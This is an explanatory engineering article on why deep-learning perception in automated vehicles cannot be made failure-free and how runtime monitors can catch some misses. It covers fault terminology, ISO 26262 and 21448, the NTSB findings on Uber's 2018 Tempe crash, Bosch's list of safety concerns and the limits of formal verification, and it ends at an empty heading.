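# Why Perception Failures in Automated Driving Cannot All Be Prevented, and What Can Catch the Rest

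## How an automated vehicle perceives, and what counts as a failure

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving, at least under some conditions. Engineers call those conditions the system's operational design domain, a term from SAE, an engineering society that sets much of the car industry's vocabulary. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) quotes SAE's full definition, which covers weather, geography, time of day and the kind of road and traffic. ISO (2022), the international standards body, adds that "designed" here means "specified", so a car can be within its specified domain and still encounter things that the people who wrote the specification never thought of. Some domains are narrow. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, the product behind *Safety Integrity Framework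 for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A robotaxi's domain can include most of a city.

Perception is the part of the system that turns sensor data into a description of the surrounding objects, road and signals. Deep neural networks now do much of this work. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, often many millions, come from training on labelled examples rather than from a programmer. These networks find road users better than the older vision software they replaced, but they still miss some. Developers can try to eliminate these failures before the car drives or catch them while it drives.

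### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a woman steps out from between two parked cars, 40 m ahead of an automated vehicle. In *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman divide what the vehicle does next into sensing, perception and control. During sensing, the camera produces a grid of colour values, and the lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, produces a cloud of points in space. The vehicle has not yet identified anything in this raw data as a pedestrian.

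The detector, a neural network, then locates each object by placing a box around it and classifies it, here ideally as "pedestrian". It also gives each box a score, and the software discards boxes whose score is too low. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames, so that the system treats separate detections as one person walking at, say, 1.4 m/s. A prediction module estimates her path over the next few seconds. If that path crosses the car's, the planner picks a new trajectory and the controllers apply the brakes.

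Glare can wash a pedestrian out of the image before any network runs. The detector can miss her, place her several metres from where she is, or label her a bicycle. It can also detect a pedestrian where nobody is standing, and the car then brakes for no reason. The tracker can lose her behind a van and treat her as a new object when she reappears, with no record of which way she was walking. Prediction can fail even when every earlier step has worked. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case from a road test. A car turning right at a T-junction detected and tracked a pedestrian correctly, but its software did not predict that the pedestrian would cross. The car did not slow down, and the human driver took over.

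A missed object, or false negative, is harder to catch than a wrong box because it leaves nothing to check. The stretch of road looks the same as one that really is empty, so planning gets no sign that anything is absent. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, call this kind of failure silent for that reason. They ran CenterPoint, a lidar detector common in research, on 6,019 recorded frames and looked at a corridor 50 m ahead of the car and 5.5 m to either side. In 918 frames, about 15%, at least one real road user had no box of the right class within 3 m. That figure overstates the danger because it lumps badly placed boxes with complete misses and treats each frame alone, when a tracker could bridge many of the gaps.

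### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, although the words mean much the same in everyday speech. They mostly use the definitions that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out in 2004 in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is an incorrect part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error.

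For the woman between the parked cars, the fault might be a training set with too few half-hidden pedestrians. The error is that the car's internal map shows empty road where she is walking. The failure is that the car drives on. Many errors never become failures, because the car may detect her in the next camera frame, the radar may pick her up, or she may step back onto the kerb.

Whether something counts as a fault, an error or a failure depends on which system is being described. When a component fails, its failure becomes a fault in the larger system. The missing box is a failure of the detector, because the planner has received a wrong description, but for the car as a whole it is so far only an error. "Perception failure" means that perception has passed on something wrong, whatever the car then does. Any protection that works during the drive has to act after that happens and before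 the car does something dangerous.

A system delivers correct service when it does what it is meant to do, which may differ from what its specification lists. A car that meets every written requirement but still runs somebody over has failed, and the fault lies in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues note that people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences.

They sort the ways of making a system dependable into four:

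- Fault prevention keeps faults out during specification, design and, for a neural network, training.
- Fault removal finds faults by testing or in use, and repairs them.
- Fault tolerance detects and handles errors during operation, so that the faults still present do not lead to failures.
- Fault forecasting estimates how many faults are left and what they are likely to do.

None of these four methods is enough alone. Design rules are imperfect, so some faults get in. Tests do not find them all, and a repair can introduce a new one, so the system also has to tolerate faults. But people design the protective mechanisms too and can make mistakes in them, so those mechanisms also need testing and fault forecasting. All four methods have goals that, in the paper's words, "can rarely if ever be fully reached". Tolerance is measured by coverage, the probability that the mechanism is effective,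 given that the error has occurred. If a monitor catches 80 of every 100 missed pedestrians, and the car reacts in time to each alarm, coverage for that class of error is 0.8.

"Avoidance" has several meanings in this literature. Avižienis and colleagues use "fault avoidance" to mean fault prevention and removal together, with the aim of a fault-free system. They also say fault tolerance aims at "failure avoidance", although tolerating faults is nearly the opposite strategy to avoiding them. Fu and colleagues write of avoiding the conditions that trigger a failure by restricting where and when the car may drive. Below, "fault avoidance" always means prevention plus removal.

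### When something is broken, and when nothing is

Two international standards divide the subject by whether anything is broken. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists typical cases, such as a photodetector that loses sensitivity or firmware that crashes. Engineers who apply the standard assume the intended function is safe and look for departures from it. Werling and colleagues illustrate the consequence with potholes. If nobody wrote a requirement that the car adapt its speed to bad road surfaces, hitting a pothole at full speed does not count as a malfunction, so the analysis does not cover it.

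ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise in a system free of such faults. Its central term is "functional insufficiency", which can be a gap in the specification or a limit of technical performance, such as a sensor's range. The woman between the parked cars may be the victim of a specification gap. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) examines a similar scene, in which a pedestrian is hidden from the car, and traces the risk to a specification that leaves out hidden areas where a pedestrian could be. No component in that car is defective. The remedy is to add such areas to the specification and require labelled examples of them in the training data.

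An insufficiency has an effect only when something on the road activates it. ISO calls that circumstance a triggering condition. The component then produces wrong output, which may make the vehicle behave hazardously. Harm follows only if somebody is in the way and nobody regains control in time. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at Bosch, give the example of a stop sign with an unfamiliar design. The training data contained no similar signs, so the network has an insufficiency, and the unfamiliar sign at the junction is the triggering condition. The network does not recognise the sign, and the car fails to stop. If the network instead mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping, the car stops even though the output is wrong.

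Under the 2004 definitions, an insufficiency is a fault because it causes an error. ISO concedes that insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because they call for different measures. Werling and colleagues, drawing on BMW's experience, say the separation causes problems for cars that drive without supervision. Developers have to keep two sets of documents consistent, and some responsibilities can end up covered by neither. They object more strongly to ISO 26262's approach of resolving every identified error. That approach does not suit perception, which keeps failing at a low but non-negligible rate. In their view, ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document that extends both standards to machine learning, does not solve the problem.

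Faults and insufficiencies can be hard to separate. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* describes a cracked lens, a hardware fault, that lets moisture condense inside, an effect of the weather. Below, "malfunction" therefore means any wrong perception output that could matter for safety, from either cause. The distinction still matters in practice, because Fu and colleagues attribute about five times as many disengagements of automated driving in California to insufficiencies as to faults.

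### What "non-deterministic" means

Insufficiencies matter more because traffic is not a fixed set of situations. Engineers often call it a non-deterministic environment, a term that covers two separate difficulties.

An automated car cannot tell for certain from what it observes what other road users will do. A woman at the kerb may walk, wait or turn back, and her posture a second earlier may be the same in each case. Werling and colleagues class this as aleatoric uncertainty, the inherent variability that more data cannot reduce. Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with measurement. Engineers could learn from a million more recordings how often people at kerbs step out, but they still would not know whether this woman will.

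The other difficulty is that no finite dataset can cover every scene a vehicle might meet. Abrecht and colleagues describe the variability of the road as practically infinite, and the possible scenes also change over time. Researchers compiled many of the detection datasets before anyone foresaw electric scooters, and a network trained on those would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. That label is a poor basis for predicting the rider's movement, because a scooter travels several times faster than a person walking.

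Randomness in training is a different matter. Training usually begins from random starting values and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data give two different networks. The effect can be large. When Yatbaz and colleagues trained one small monitoring network with three different random seeds, the share of faulty frames it flagged at a fixed threshold averaged 66%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Once training is over, though, the constants stay put, and the network normally gives the same output for the same input. (Tiny differences can occur, for instance when parallel hardware adds numbers in a varying order.)

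A detector that misses a certain pedestrian in a certain image will miss her in that image every time. This failure is systematic, but it looks random on the road because the exact image never recurs. If she stands half a metre to the left, or a cloud covers the sun, the detector can find her again. Ordinary software can fail in a similar way. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault elusive when the combination of internal state and outside requests that activates it is so complex that engineers can hardly reproduce it.

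A backup computer running the same network protects well against a burnt-out chip, because hardware components tend to fail independently. But if the network misses a pedestrian, a backup that receives the same image will miss her too. Protecting against such reproducible design faults calls for channels that developers have designed and built separately.

### What kind of claim this is

Some perception failures will remain on open roads however well developers specify, train, test, restrict and repair an automated vehicle. This claim is empirical and statistical. No theorem rules out a perfect pedestrian detector, and in a closed setting with a short list of possible scenes, developers might be able to check every case. Werling and colleagues consider the requirement that a car detect any pedestrian within 50 m, with an error of at most 1 m along the direction of travel. They write that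 current perception systems cannot meet this requirement with "probability 1". Intensive testing always turns up violations, and improvements never make it certain that the system will handle the next new combination of circumstances.

A clean test record does not prove that a sensor will never fail. If a sensor detects all of 1,000 representative pedestrians, Werling and colleagues put its failure probability at 1/1002. Their figures follow the rule (k + 1)/(n + 2), for k misses in n encounters, which assumes that every failure probability was equally likely before the test. The estimate falls as n grows but never reaches zero, which is part of why test mileage is such slow evidence. Because the formula would give a nonzero estimate even for a perfect sensor, the estimate reflects the limits of a finite test and does not establish that the sensor can fail.

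A car whose perception will sometimes fail is not necessarily unsafe. ISO defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, not of all risk. The BMW engineers who concede that such failures will happen were describing a system that had gone through regulatory approval.

### Who takes over

What happens after a failure depends partly on the level of automation. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by the roles of the human user and the system in driving and in the fallback, the response when something goes wrong. Up to level 2, the driver watches the road throughout and is the fallback. At level 3, the system does all the driving in the conditions it is designed for, but a person who may be busy with something else has to be ready to take over. At level 4, the system provides the fallback itself, usually by a minimal risk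 manoeuvre such as pulling over and stopping. In a review of monitoring methods by Yatbaz and colleagues, an alarm therefore leads to a handover at level 3 and to a minimal risk manoeuvre at level 4.

Both responses need a trigger. By ISO's definition, the fallback starts after a failure, or once someone or something detects an insufficiency or potentially hazardous behaviour. A level 3 user reading e-mail has no duty to look out for pedestrians the detector missed, and a level 4 car may have nobody on board. If the detector misses the woman between the parked cars and no other part of the system registers the miss, the system makes no request to the user and starts no manoeuvre.

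## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian the design did not allow for

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. Uber intended the system to drive itself on pre-mapped routes, which corresponds to level 4. During development, an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

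The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates transport accidents without assigning legal liability. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from data the car recorded. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so in ISO's terms the cause was a functional insufficiency.

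### From first detection to impact

The car was in the right-hand lane at 71 km/h (44 mph), and Herzberg was walking from its left to its right. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, about 107 m ahead, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The system tracked her until the crash but kept changing how it classified her. Its four classes were vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, and "other" for unknown objects.

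| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
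| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

One and a half seconds before impact, the software treated her as a stationary object partly blocking the lane and planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan no longer worked, and the system registered an emergency for the first time.

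The system then held back from braking for one second. Uber used this delay, which it called "action suppression", because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 m/s³. During that second the system checked whether the hazard was real, and the operator could take over, although she got no alert that the delay had begun.

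The pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact. By then the system could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and it was not designed to brake hard only to reduce the force of a crash, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h, and she braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

The pause probably mattered less than it seems to, because the car needed to react earlier to miss Herzberg altogether. The recorded speeds put it about 22 m from her when the pause began, and stopping from its speed at that point takes about 27 m at 7 m/s². If the system had started braking at once, a rough calculation with its jerk limit gives an impact at 50 to 55 km/h. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted afterwards, the same calculation gives about 35 km/h, a speed that pedestrians survive far more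 often.

### Why detection did not lead to a prediction

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. Vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane were normally assigned the goal of following that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions and treated it as new.

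Each time the software changed Herzberg's class, it stopped linking her new position to her earlier ones. Speed and direction can't be calculated from a single position, so the software treated her as stationary. The lane widths in the NTSB report imply that she walked roughly 9 m across the road in those 5.6 seconds, or about 1.6 m/s. Two lidar positions a second apart would have shown that movement, and extending it in a straight line would have put her in the car's lane as the car arrived. The software had these measurements but predicted a collision only once she was already in front of the car.

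Keeping the history might not have been enough, though. At 3.9 seconds and again at 2.5, her classification briefly stayed the same, so the software had a little history to use. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because it assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles.

Some designs keep tracking an object through much longer interruptions. The tracker in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) drops an object only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row.

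### Would a better specification have saved her?

Uber's design did not consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. According to the fuller explanation in the NTSB report, the system could identify these pedestrians but gave them no explicit goal. It could still predict a crossing from their measured velocity, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as one, so this did not help her. News coverage often described the flaw more strongly. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the system could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. One sentence in the NTSB report can be read that way, but the fuller explanation does not support that reading.

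There is a strong case that better prevention would have closed the gap. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber trained them for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, but its software did not account for jaywalkers. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, said in a separate statement that over 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections.

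Uber was also able to fix the design. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, its software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point, and it kept an object's history when the object's classification changed. Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. That version classified Herzberg correctly at 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

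This result should be discounted somewhat, because Uber ran the simulation itself on a scene it already knew, and NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* mentions that the new software also contained other changes. But an ordinary hazard analysis should have put jaywalkers into the specification before anyone drove the route, and Herzberg would probably have lived if the specification had included them.

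That argument works because everybody already knew about jaywalkers, but it is much weaker for behaviour that nobody has thought of yet. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) calls listing all the corner cases "a daunting task", and no test can show that such a list is complete. An entry on the list also helps only if the software classifies the object correctly. A rule that pedestrians may cross anywhere does not help a woman whom the software classes as a vehicle. Developers could add people pushing bicycles, then people pulling carts or riding mobility scooters, and each can appear in the dark or from behind a van. More training examples would make the classes more reliable, but training also has limits.

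Instead of listing behaviours, developers could, for example, require the car to allow for any object, whatever its class, moving in any direction at up to some speed. This would cover far more than a list, but a car that had to allow for everyone on the pavement stepping out at any moment would barely move through a city. Developers therefore narrow the assumption by predicting what people are likely to do, and those predictions can again fail to allow for somebody. The requirement also protects only people the perception system has detected.

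### What a monitor could have used

While driving, the car could have detected two warning signs without knowing what Herzberg was. The system's lidar-based classification of her changed at least six times in four seconds, and a solid object remained in the road ahead, moving steadily towards the car's lane.

A check for unstable classification can be very simple. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) describes rules that run alongside a neural network and flag implausible output. One of them, written for medical classification, fires when the class changes from A to B and back to A within 30 seconds. Uber's lidar-based classification of Herzberg changed from "other" to "vehicle" and back to "other", so the same rule would have fired about 3.8 seconds before impact, which was 2.6 seconds before the system registered any emergency. The car was then some 72 m away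 and could have stopped with steady braking of about 3 m/s², less than half of what Uber's software allowed.

Developers can overlook this kind of instability if they test on individual images. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic sign recognition, treats flickering labels as a distinct type of failure that appears only in continuous video. A classifier can score well on accuracy and still change labels often enough to disrupt the functions that depend on it.

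Whether a monitor catches such a failure also depends on its exact rule. In *PerceMon*, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) built a monitor that checks detections from frame to frame, and one of their simulated scenes has a cyclist crossing a badly lit road. Their first rule requires any object detected with high confidence to have existed in the previous frame, unless it is near the edge of the image. Their second requires the object's boxes in successive frames to overlap by at least 30%. Neither rule checks the object's class. If the tracker had kept one identity for Herzberg, she could have passed both rules while her label kept changing. If each new class had created a new identity, the first rule should have flagged her. The monitor's rule language can also compare classes, so it could express a rule that flags such label changes. The paper reports computing times, about half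 a millisecond per frame with ten objects, but not how many failures the rules catch.

Antonante and colleagues do compare classes. Their test matches objects by position, between two sensors or between successive readings from one sensor, and fails if the matched objects have different classes. It would have failed early for Herzberg, since the radar classed her as a vehicle and the lidar classed her as unknown 0.4 seconds later. In simulated drives with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, their best method correctly identified whether each possible fault was present about 93% of the time. They designed the scenes to put perception under stress, so that figure may not carry over to ordinary traffic.

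The main doubt about such alarms is how often they would sound on a normal drive, which none of this work shows. Labels may also flicker on bushes or distant parked cars. Uber introduced its pause because of false alarms, and unnecessary braking can itself be dangerous. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that Uber recorded in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

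A monitor could reduce that drawback by responding mildly. If an object's classification keeps changing, that is a good reason to stop trusting predictions based on it, even though it does not prove danger. The system could instead use the object's measured position and velocity, and slow down if the object's path might cross the car's. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) argues that a system does not need to classify an obstacle to avoid it.

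Herzberg's case would have been easy for a monitor to catch, because the sensors had registered her and the system kept changing its label for her. The silent misses that Yatbaz and colleagues describe are harder to catch because the system never labels the object, so there are no label changes for a monitor to detect.

### The factory brakes, the operator and the company

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both could respond to pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between competing commands.

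Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the SUV was travelling at about 69 km/h, the highest speed for which Volvo had designed the pedestrian function. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, the standard car either stopped in time or slowed down significantly. The conflict between Uber's and Volvo's systems was also solvable. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command takes priority.

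The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and it names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

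It also lists Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. The operator in this crash had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though the checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) cites an analysis that also found undue pressure to deliver a working system.

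According to the NTSB, Arizona's lax supervision of the testing also contributed to the crash, as did Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by methamphetamine.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green finds it inexplicable that the NTSB describes the operator's loss of vigilance as inevitable but names her as the probable cause and Uber only as a contributor. His objection is a good one. She broke a rule she knew, but the NTSB itself writes that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, and Uber had made her its main protection against a system it expected to fail sometimes. In 2019, prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable.

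## Bosch's list of safety concerns: what training cannot remove

Uber's engineers could correct the rule about crosswalks because somebody had written it. A detector's rules for recognising pedestrians come from training, so a developer who dislikes the result can only change the data or the training procedure and try again.

Willers, Sudholt and two other engineers at Bosch, the German car-parts supplier, listed nine "safety concerns" about this process in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) and matched them with ten countermeasures. Most of the concerns are underlying causes of functional insufficiencies. Abrecht and colleagues later expanded the list to fourteen and grouped the concerns by whether they come from the open world, the data, the network itself or the way developers evaluate it. They omitted most countermeasures because these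 depend on the particular system. Both lists are based on engineering experience and earlier research, not new measurements, so they explain how a network can fail but not how often.

### When the data do not match the road

A network trained on labelled examples learns correlations between pixels and bounding boxes that may hold only where the road resembles the recordings. If wheelchair users are rare in the data, errors on them add little to the training loss, and the finished detector may miss them. Other mismatches are much harder for a person to notice. A different camera, or different processing of the same camera's images, changes the pixel values even if the scene is identical.

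Willers and colleagues recommend that developers plan data collection by listing the conditions that matter, including weather, road types, kinds of object and small differences in sensor mounting. Developers then check that the recordings contain these conditions in suitable proportions. Because people write the list in human terms, developers should also search the raw data for gaps the list missed.

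This narrows the gap but does not close it, and adding data can create new problems. Extra examples of an underrepresented group may affect performance on other groups. Adding rare scenes to a test set makes its error rate a poorer estimate of the error rate on the road, because the estimate assumes that each kind of scene is as common in the test set as in traffic. Developers can also generate artificial images, but images that look realistic to a person may still differ from camera images in ways that affect the network.

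Even if the training data matched the road perfectly, the match would not last. New vehicles such as electric scooters appear, seasons and fashions change, and sensors age, so the scenes a car meets drift away from those its developers trained it on. Engineers call this "distribution shift". Willers and colleagues propose regular updates, in which cars send unfamiliar scenes to a data centre, developers train and validate a new network there, and the cars receive it over the air or in a workshop. But each update arrives after the change, and the car drives with the old network until then. The car also needs some mechanism to recognise a scene as unfamiliar before it can report it.

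### How many scenes would be enough?

Suppose developers describe each scene by twenty factors, such as the time of day, the rain, the type of road and how much of a pedestrian is hidden, and allow five values for each. That gives 5²⁰ combinations, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. A million labelled scenes cover at most one combination in 95 million. A dataset a thousand times larger would still cover at most one in 95,000.

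The task is easier than these numbers make it look, because some combinations cannot occur and networks generalise between scenes. A detector trained on pedestrians in rain and on pedestrians at night will often detect one on a rainy night. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, therefore suggest covering every combination of values only within each small group of factors, such as each pair. Twenty factors form 190 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, which gives 4,750 combinations to cover. Each scene covers 190 of them, and a standard construction covers all 4,750 in 50 scenes. Cheng and colleagues prove that the data needed for full coverage grow exponentially with the number of factors, but only polynomially for pairs or any other fixed group size.

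Some evidence suggests that this is enough to learn from. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount and diversity of training data in controlled experiments and found that success on unseen combinations depended on diversity rather than sheer quantity. They also prove that a network can generalise perfectly from few combinations if it represents each concept as a separate component and adds the components up. In robot tasks, *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) found that training on all pairs could support strong performance on unseen combinations. For testing, *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs exposed more than 90% of software failures.

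So a developer should prefer a varied dataset to a merely large one. But the existing image networks that Uselis and colleagues tested generalised imperfectly. The 90% figure comes from software in general and may not apply to detectors. Some failures also require a combination of more than two factors. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, give the example of moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking. Each is ordinary, and a dataset could contain every pair of them without containing all four together.

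Developers could cover groups of four as well. Twenty factors would give about 3 million combinations, but each scene covers 4,845 of them, so the number of scenes would stay manageable. A bigger difficulty is that coverage counts only the factors somebody thought to list. Each combination also stands for countless different images, and a detector that handles one may fail on another. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) concludes that this makes it difficult to argue from sampled scenes to the whole design domain. According to *TestifAI* (2026), it is still hard to predict how a network will behave under several disturbances at once.

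### Brittleness and misplaced confidence

A network is brittle if a small change to an image can greatly change the network's output without changing what the image means. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that classified a monkey as a person after researchers pasted a guitar over the picture. A little noise or a change in the light can make the bounding box around a pedestrian disappear for a few frames and then reappear. Attackers can exploit the same weakness by putting a sticker on a traffic sign, which is far easier than breaking into the car's computer.

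One countermeasure is adversarial training. For each training image, an algorithm searches for the small alteration that most disturbs the network, and then trains the network to give the right answer anyway. Another method calculates a guaranteed limit on the damage that such alterations can do, but makes training much slower. In 2020, Willers and colleagues considered these the only two accepted defences that worked at least partly. Researchers had broken several others soon after they were published, including one that compressed each image before the network processed it.

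Both methods protect against a type of alteration that the developer has chosen in advance, such as a change of at most a few brightness levels in each pixel. They offer no guarantee that the network will detect a pedestrian in an unusual pose. Adversarial training can also make a network worse on ordinary images or less robust to some other disturbances.

Brittleness matters more because the network's score can stay high when its output is wrong, so the car may not get a signal to slow down or rely more on its radar. The usual scores come from softmax, a function that divides a total of one among a fixed list of classes. An object that belongs to none of them still gets a score for each, and one of those scores can be high. With a common type of network, scores can get arbitrarily close to one for inputs far from the training data.

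Developers can calibrate the scores so that about 90% of the boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct. They can also run the network several times with random parts switched off and treat disagreement between the runs as a sign of uncertainty. But calibration gets worse on data unlike the training data, which is where the car most needs a warning. A monitor can still use a score as one input, but a high score does not show that the detection is right.

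### Labels and metrics that hide failures

People draw most of the labelled boxes that networks learn from, and Abrecht and colleagues call perfect labelling "an elusive goal". If people leave out pedestrians who are mostly hidden behind parked cars, the network learns to treat such pedestrians as background. If the test data have the same gap, the evaluation counts each miss as correct. Written guidelines and checks reduce these errors, but somebody still has to decide how much of a person must be visible to need a box.

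Test results can also look too good because the test data are too similar to the training data. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so a developer who splits them at random between the two sets is partly testing the network on images it has memorized. Willers and colleagues recommend recording test data on different days and in different places. In Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street images, each city appears in only one set.

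The choice of metric influences which detector a company puts in its cars, although it doesn't cause the detector to miss anyone. Common metrics average over all objects. Willers and colleagues imagine a car travelling at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 m away, a minute's drive. An averaging metric counts this the same as failing to detect someone directly in front of the car, which makes the detector look more dangerous than it is. Averaging can also make a detector look safer than it is. If most pedestrians in the test set are large and unobstructed, poor detection of half-hidden ones will hardly affect the score.

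The remedy is to give more weight to objects that matter for the car's next move and to misses that last several frames, since a tracker can bridge a miss in a single frame. The 50 m corridor in which Yatbaz and colleagues counted CenterPoint's misses follows the first idea. Even with a better metric, developers still have to decide what score is good enough. Willers and colleagues write that in many cases nobody can derive this threshold analytically, and that when developers have done enough about a concern remains an open question. Collecting enough examples of rare dangerous situations by chance would also take an impractical amount of driving.

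### Why mathematical proof does not fill the gap

Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a defined set, whereas a test checks one input at a time. The set is typically all images that differ from a given photograph by no more than a small amount per pixel, and a successful proof means that none of them can change the network's answer. Researchers compare verification tools every year, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which measured scalability and speed. Each tool receives a network and a specification, the precise statement it has to prove or refute.

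The natural specification for a pedestrian detector would be that the network draws a correct box in every image containing a pedestrian. Making this precise would require defining which of all possible grids of colour values contain one. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) argues that rules can only partly capture a human category like "pedestrian", and that people also need examples. A pedestrian may be crouching, wearing a costume or carrying a mattress. A complete definition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and companies train networks because they cannot write one.

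The training set cannot replace a specification, because it contains a finite number of cases, whereas a specification covers all cases, including those nobody has recorded. Salay and Czarnecki assessed the effect on ISO 26262, weighting each software method in the standard by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods no longer apply. If a specification existed but nobody could interpret the network, testing would barely be affected, but about three quarters of the verification methods would be lost. One of these is code review. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) also consider it inapplicable to a network with hundreds of millions of constants.

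Engineers therefore verify inputs they can define, usually by treating small regions around the training examples as if they were the full set of valid inputs, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). A proof about one photograph of the woman between the parked cars then covers slight noise in that photograph, but not her standing half a metre to the left, because that changes many pixels by large amounts. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) reports "the lack of real guarantees for unseen data" as one of the lessons from building such a network.

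*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tries to get around the missing definition by using a second network in its place, such as one trained to recognise stop signs. A tool can then try to prove that the car's main network makes the car slow down whenever the second network detects a sign. But if the second network misses a sign, the property being proved doesn't cover that case, so the proof can succeed even though the car drives on. Training the two networks on different data makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

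*Generate and Verify* (2020) instead uses a network that generates images from a small number of meaningful parameters. A verification tool can then check a whole range of those parameters and, if the proof fails, produce an image on which perception goes wrong. This covers more than pixel noise and can find failures that sampling would miss. The guarantee still applies only to images the generator can produce, and how well these match real camera images is a statistical question. Faster verification tools would not solve this problem, because they can prove only properties that someone has been able to specify.

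### Which weaknesses matter most?

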